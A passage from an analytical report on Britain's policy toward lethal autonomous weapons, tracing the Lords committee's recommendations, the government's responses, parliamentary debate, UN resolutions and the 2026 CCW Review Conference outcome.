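Most of the other recommendations concerned how the ministry works. The committee asked for standards for testing autonomous weapons, while admitting that it may be impossible to test one against every situation it could meet. It wanted independent executives to overhaul military AI procurement, and it wanted the ministry to address the pay gap with companies, since it offered about half of what they paid. It also asked for annual figures on AI spending and for Parliament to get more time and information, adding that ministers must not use secrecy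 "to sidestep accountability".

### What the government accepted and refused

In its February 2024 response, the ministry agreed that operators need proper training in the technology, law and ethics of autonomous weapons, and said it would continue to explore licensing operators. It promised to publish the minutes, membership and terms of reference of its AI ethics panel. It also said it would consider an independent body to advise on procurement.

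Officials agreed with the committee on many other points, including human control, standards for responsible AI and ministers' accountability to Parliament, and said the work was already under way. They called the existing testing procedures "robust and effective" and promised to update them where necessary. They were more candid about consulting the public, which they said was "not widespread practice within Defence".

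The government explicitly refused to define autonomous weapons. Officials argued that the proposed definition covered what a weapon could do but not the controls on it, so a ban might include a weapon whose autonomous mode the armed forces had disabled. The committee had not asked for a ban on all fully autonomous weapons, although this would be a fair objection to a badly drafted ban. The ministry also objected on political grounds, because campaigners and some states treated any official definition as the starting point for a treaty, which officials called "a threat to UK Defence interests".

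This answer was hard to reconcile with Goldie's earlier complaint that states had not agreed on definitions. The ministry was refusing to adopt a definition partly because one might lead to a treaty. It was also declining to use at home wording that Britain had co-sponsored in Geneva less than a year earlier.

The table compares the main requests made by the coalition's members with the committee's recommendations and the government's answers.

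| Subject | Coalition members' request | Committee's recommendation | Government's answer, February 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| International rules | A legally binding instrument | An "effective international instrument", binding or not | No commitment; IHL is an effective framework and the CCW is the right forum |
| Weapons that target people | A ban | No specific ban; prohibit systems that cannot comply with IHL | No specific answer; IHL already forbids unlawful use |
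| Definition | A broad one, based on sensors determining when and where force occurs | Definitions of "fully" and "partially" autonomous weapons | Refused |
| Human control | Legal duties to understand a weapon and limit its area and duration | Meaningful human control in every AI-enabled autonomous weapon that Britain deploys | Agreed, as existing policy; no minimum |
| Weapons that go on learning in use | A ban if the target profile can change without human approval | Thresholds for a new legal review | A new review would be appropriate after a material change; no thresholds |
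| Scrutiny | An independent AI regulator that also covers the military | More information for Parliament and more openness from the ethics panel | Already committed to informing Parliament; panel papers to follow |

On nuclear weapons, the government repeated its promise to keep human political control "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems". The promise does not rule out AI in nuclear command, so it falls short of the prohibition the committee wanted. The ministry also declined to commit to annual spending figures. Officials compared the task to pricing the AI inside a smartphone, though they said they were looking for a better method.

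### The critics and the Lords debate

The UK campaign responded to the committee's report by urging the government to support an international treaty, as Computer Weekly's *Lords committee urges caution on UK use of autonomous weapons* reported. Drone Wars UK's *Proceed in Harmony* later dismissed the government's reply to the committee as "a public relations document" that described what the ministry already planned to do. Drone Wars UK also objected that ministers promised to hold irresponsible users of military AI to account while counting Israel as a partner, despite reports that Israeli forces were using AI to choose targets in Gaza.

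Much of the response fits that description, since officials presented even opening up the ethics panel as work in progress. Drone Wars UK did welcome some of it. The ministry had acknowledged that legal reviews would need to adapt to AI, and was preparing the detailed instructions campaigners had long requested on how the armed forces should apply its ethical principles.

Peers debated the report on 19 April 2024. Lord Lisvane gave the government "two cheers". He welcomed its commitments on human control, training and the ethics panel, but regretted its refusal to adopt a definition of autonomous weapons or commit to an international instrument. Lord Mitchell, another member of the committee, called the response "tepid and, on occasion, wrong". Lord Browne compared regulating weapons without defining them to making a suit for a man whose measurements are secret.

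Some members also showed little enthusiasm for the international recommendation during the debate. Lord Hamilton, who had signed the report, said he was less supportive of the recommendation than he perhaps should have been and was certain that nothing would happen. Lord Houghton said the committee had learned from the inquiry how well the armed forces of "more civilised societies" already regulated lethal force, and he did not want undue caution to hold up progress. The recommendation's open wording may have made it easier for such members to sign the same report as Lord Clement-Jones, who asked in the debate whether ministers would support negotiating a legally binding instrument by 2026.

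Earl Attlee, a Conservative who had not sat on the committee, explained the military difficulty most clearly. He first described a drone that attacks parked tanks because it cannot tell that their crews, sitting round campfires some distance away, have given up. He then turned to Ukraine, where each side jams the signals between the other's drones and their pilots. He argued that an army fighting for survival would have to let its drones choose their own targets unless a treaty forbade it, and that such a treaty would be hard to negotiate.

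The February paper had avoided a direct answer on the international instrument, but the Earl of Minto, replying as defence minister, said the government did not support the call for a swift agreement, which would be "a gift to our adversaries". He argued that states that ignored the law could use a definition to restrict the weapons and research of states that obeyed it, and that the real safeguard was human involvement throughout a weapon's life.

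Minto's worry about unequal compliance is serious, and Attlee's example shows the harm it could do. But the worry applies less well to the instrument the committee had described, which would prohibit only systems that could not comply with IHL. Britain already said it would not use weapons unlawfully, so it would lose little unless the instrument was badly drafted. Lord Clement-Jones had asked how new law would threaten British defence interests, but Minto said he had no time to deal with Clement-Jones's many questions on international law and promised to write to him.

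The minister told peers that the ministry had spent more than £54 million on AI research in the last financial year and that its investment in other AI activities was close to £400 million. Baroness Anderson, speaking for Labour, which would take office less than three months later, asked whether the government might accept an agreed framework in place of a definition, but she did not ask for a treaty.

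## Has Britain moved towards a treaty at the United Nations?

Labour has been as cautious in government as Baroness Anderson was in that debate. Under both parties, Britain has voted at the UN to discuss autonomous weapons but has not supported a treaty. In September 2025 it did not join a group of 42 states that were ready to negotiate, even though the talks would have been held in the forum Britain prefers.

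### Geneva or New York

British ministers want work on autonomous weapons to stay in the CCW in Geneva, where a single state can block a decision. By 2023, Russia was using the consensus rule to block everything except a few more days of discussion each year, according to Article 36's *Lords Inquiry on AI in weapons systems*. The General Assembly could vote to open treaty talks over Russia's objections, but it could not make Russia join the treaty.

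A government might prefer Geneva because it wants rules that the main military powers accept, or because it wants no new rules and expects the consensus requirement to block them. Britain gives the first reason, and its proposals in Geneva show what kind of rules it had in mind.

Britain joined the consensus behind eleven non-binding guiding principles. It also suggested that states work together on "best practices" for human control, according to UNA-UK's *Summary of recent UK parliamentary engagement on autonomous weapons*, and co-sponsored the draft articles of March 2023. The American delegate described the articles as clarifying how international humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and setting out measures to implement it, according to the official record of the UN General Assembly's *First Committee 28th meeting* (2023). All these proposals would help states apply existing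 law.

In September 2022, Lord Clement-Jones asked how the government would respond to the problems autonomous weapons pose for global governance. Ministers named the CCW, NATO, UNESCO and two other bodies as places to work with partners, but not the General Assembly. But the next month, Britain endorsed a joint statement on the weapons by 70 states in the Assembly. The endorsement showed that Britain would discuss the weapons there, but it was not evidence of a new position on a treaty, which Goldie had rejected only weeks earlier.

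### The resolution of 2023

In 2023 Austria and other states drafted the UN General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons. They wanted the Secretary-General to collect the views of states and others and report back the following year. The request was modest, but it would bring the subject into a forum where Russia had no veto.

Richard Moyes had already appeared before the Lords committee in June, where his one recommendation to the government was to support the resolution. The UK campaign had also sent the committee written evidence in which, as Article 36 noted, it asked the government to take part in "any and all international processes" on regulating these weapons.

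On 30 September Taniel Yusef wrote to the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, and the Defence Secretary, Grant Shapps, on behalf of WILPF's British section. In WILPF's *United Nations General Assembly Resolution on Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2023), she asked Britain to co-sponsor the resolution and vote for it in the First Committee and then in the full Assembly. Sunak wanted Britain to lead on AI governance, so Yusef quoted a recent parliamentary report warning that the government's approach risked "falling behind the pace of development of AI".

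A few days later, UNA-UK and several human rights organisations sent an open letter to the Foreign Secretary, James Cleverly. UNA-UK's *Open Letter* described the vote as a chance to respond to the Secretary-General's call for a treaty by 2026. Donaldson left UNA-UK around this time, and nothing connects him with the letter.

The Foreign Office replied in late October that it was "considering the resolution seriously" and had discussed the text with the sponsors. It welcomed the recognition of progress in the CCW and repeated that existing law was sufficient. In UNA-UK's *UK Government responds to calls to safeguard against the serious risks*, the UK campaign called it "incredible and grossly inadequate" that, days before the vote, the government would not state its position. By then 25 states had joined Austria as sponsors, ten of them NATO members. The campaign also complained that ministers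 had left the 2022 joint statement out of their evidence to the Lords inquiry.

The criticism was a little harsh. Governments often wait for the final text before they announce a vote, and British officials had at least tried to influence this one. On 1 November Britain voted for the resolution, which the First Committee adopted by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. The committee also voted separately on eleven of the resolution's paragraphs, and according to the UN General Assembly record, Britain supported all of them, including the request for a report.

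### Why a vote for talks is not a vote for a treaty

Several states explained their votes that day, and those votes often did not match their positions on a treaty. The United States voted in favour, but its delegate said the time was "not right" to begin negotiating a binding instrument and that her government would not support a process parallel to the CCW. Australia also voted in favour and took almost the same position. Both countries had sponsored the draft articles with Britain, and both said states had to clarify existing law before negotiating a treaty.

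China abstained, although its delegate said it would support a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons once states had agreed on matters such as definitions. He objected to opening a new discussion in the Assembly and said the text blurred the difference between autonomous weapons and lethal ones. Pakistan, which wanted a new CCW protocol with prohibitions and regulations, voted in favour, though the resolution committed its supporters to little more than a report.

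Russia voted against the resolution. Its delegate argued that IHL "fully applies" to these weapons and does not need updating, which is close to Britain's legal case. He concluded that the Assembly should leave the subject alone, while Britain was willing to discuss it there as long as the CCW remained the main forum. The two governments disagreed about where states should discuss these weapons, not about whether they should make new law. The full Assembly adopted the resolution on 22 December 2023, and Britain contributed to the report with its 2024 submission.

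### Labour's first year

In September 2024 the new Prime Minister, Keir Starmer, told the General Assembly that armed forces were deploying technologies like AI "without agreed rules", and promised that Britain would "lead again". The speech prompted Lord Browne to ask Lord Coaker about a treaty, according to UK Defence Journal. Coaker pointed to the CCW and said Britain was working "constructively and proactively" to fulfil the GGE's mandate.

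That mandate, from late 2023, was to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The elements could become a treaty, a political declaration or something in between. Supporters and opponents of a treaty could therefore work on the same text, and Coaker could promise to help with it without accepting that it should be binding.

On 5 November 2024 Britain voted for a second resolution, as Coaker confirmed in a written answer on Parallel Parliament. According to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*, the First Committee adopted it by 161 votes to 3, with 13 abstentions. The resolution provided for talks in New York in 2025 that would include every state for the first time.

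The UK campaign was hopeful when it held its parliamentary roundtable on 4 February 2025. In its account, which UNA-UK republished, it mentioned "early signs" of a shift in Starmer's speech and described Britain's position as very close to that of the ICRC. Alexander Kmentt, the Austrian diplomat responsible for disarmament, told the meeting that some Western states hesitated to go ahead without Russia and China. He thought waiting for them could do harm, because terrorist groups might soon be able to use such weapons. Panel members suggested that willing states could negotiate outside the UN.

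Alexi Drew of the ICRC made the argument closest to the government's own. She accepted that there was no gap in the law itself, but said there was one in how states interpreted it, and that some interpretations had allowed permissive uses of autonomous weapons. Britain could agree and still answer that guidelines would be enough to settle the interpretation, which was the purpose of its proposals in Geneva. But a state with a permissive interpretation could ignore guidelines more easily than a treaty it had joined.

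Ninety-six states attended the talks in New York in May 2025. Britain helped to lead a joint statement there that called the CCW "the international community's best opportunity to make progress". Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* argued that the statement's real purpose was to stop states from discussing the subject outside Geneva. The wording does not prove that, because Britain had long said it preferred the CCW. Even so, Britain had voted for the New York talks and then used them to argue that the work belonged in the CCW.

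### The Strategic Defence Review

In 2025 the government published its Strategic Defence Review, which includes autonomous weapons in its plans for the armed forces. MPs discussed these weapons in the Commons on 30 June. UNA-UK cited that exchange in its report of a later roundtable on the review, and quoted the Armed Forces minister, Luke Pollard, as saying that compliance with international humanitarian law was "absolutely essential". Pollard also committed Britain to international dialogue on lethal autonomy, but did not back a treaty.

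The Labour MP Markus Campbell-Savours chaired the roundtable, which the campaign held with the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Human Rights. He pointed out that the review predicts Britain's competitors are "unlikely to adhere to common ethical standards" but does not set out how Britain will make sure it adheres to them itself. The government could use the same prediction as an argument against a treaty, since competitors who ignore ethical standards might ignore a treaty too.

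Noah Sylvia of the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank, explained why autonomy is hard to define in practice. Armed forces increasingly connect sensors, uncrewed vehicles and software in one network, so part of a decision may be made on a drone and part on a distant server. A treaty that listed forbidden machines might not cover such a network. Bonnie Docherty, of Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School, suggested basing the rules on human control and accountability instead, so that they would still apply as the technology changed.

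All the speakers on the panel also agreed that an operator who has only seconds to approve a target chosen by a machine does not have meaningful control. Under the definition most campaigners use, such a weapon might not count as autonomous, because a person still intervenes before each attack. A treaty would need to cover that case, or a state could avoid the rules by adding a token human approval step.

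Andrew Bailey, the UK campaign's coordinator, said more than 120 states now backed treaty negotiations. He cited Gospel and Lavender, two systems that reportedly use personal data to score people as potential targets. Both help people choose targets but do not fire weapons, so they illustrate the danger of people approving targets too quickly better than the danger of full autonomy.

### The states that were ready to negotiate

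On 5 September 2025 Brazil told the GGE, on behalf of 42 states, that the group's draft was a good enough basis for negotiations. The Dutch chair had been revising this "rolling text" from session to session since 2024. France, Germany and more than a dozen other European states supported the statement but, as Article 36 reported, Britain did not.

The clearest evidence of how little Britain had moved is that it did not join the 42 states that wanted to negotiate inside the CCW, where Britain had said the work belonged. Russia and the United States would have taken part, and the consensus rule would have allowed Britain to reject the result. Some of the states that support negotiating on the text have not said that the result should be binding. Britain could therefore have joined them without promising to accept a treaty.

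The draft was also closer to British policy than to the campaign's demands. It called for "appropriate human judgement and control" but did not ban weapons that target people. Article 36 considers such a ban critical for protecting civilians. The campaigners blamed a lack of political direction and the "knee-jerk anxiety" of officials. Another explanation is that Britain still agreed with the United States and Australia, its partners in 2023, that the law had to be clarified first. It may also have feared that once negotiations began, it would be hard to resist pressure to accept a binding result.

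Seven weeks later, in the UK government's *Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* (2025), the British diplomat Sarah Macrory told the First Committee that the GGE had "made significant progress", but she did not call for negotiations. She announced that Britain had become the 99th party to the CCW's fifth protocol, a binding agreement on unexploded munitions, so the government has no general objection to the kind of instrument the campaign wants. She also said that Russia's invasion of Ukraine had led some states to make "difficult decisions" about their membership of disarmament treaties. Seeing neighbours reconsider their treaties may make governments slower to sign others.

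On 6 November 2025 the First Committee adopted a third resolution, by 156 votes to 5 with 8 abstentions. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* gives these totals but not how each country voted, and it does not list Britain among the sponsors. The resolution called on CCW members to finish the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiation". It encouraged states to hold "further exchanges" but did not provide for another round of talks in New York. This left Geneva as the main forum, as Britain had wanted.

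### The Review Conference of 2026

The GGE's mandate ran out at the end of 2026, so the CCW's members had to decide at their Review Conference that November what would follow. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted 76 states ready to negotiate on the group's text by 4 September, up from 46 at the end of 2025. Seventy of them were parties to the CCW, a majority of its members, but the CCW does not make decisions by majority.

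It is unclear whether Britain was among the 30 newcomers. British delegates spoke at least five times at the group's session in March, but in her answer of 20 October, Uma Kumaran did not mention the group's text or any negotiations on it. According to UK Parliament, she said that Britain had co-sponsored a different UN resolution, on AI in the military domain, and contributed to the Secretary-General's report on that subject. Britain also co-sponsors a series of international meetings on responsible military AI.

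On 20 November the Review Conference gave the experts until 2028 to continue drafting. Members could not agree to start negotiating a new protocol and left the experts to recommend whether their text should be legally binding, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (*自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く*, 2026). The Secretary-General's 2026 deadline for a treaty would therefore pass before negotiations had even started. *Killer Robots and the Failure to Regulate AI Warfare* (Overton, 2026), written for the British charity Action on Armed Violence, described the outcome as a failure to agree binding rules after 13 years of talks.

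Midway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Automated Decision Research had counted 130 in September. The larger figure includes every state that has expressed general support since the monitoring began, while the smaller one may include only positions that states took in the CCW.

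The conference decided by consensus, so Britain must at least have chosen not to block the new mandate. States that wanted a treaty at once and states that wanted none made the same choice, so the decision is little evidence of what British diplomats argued for. The old mandate allowed them to help write the text without deciding what legal force it should have. Under the new mandate, the experts are supposed to recommend what that force should be, and Britain can block the recommendation if it still opposes a treaty.
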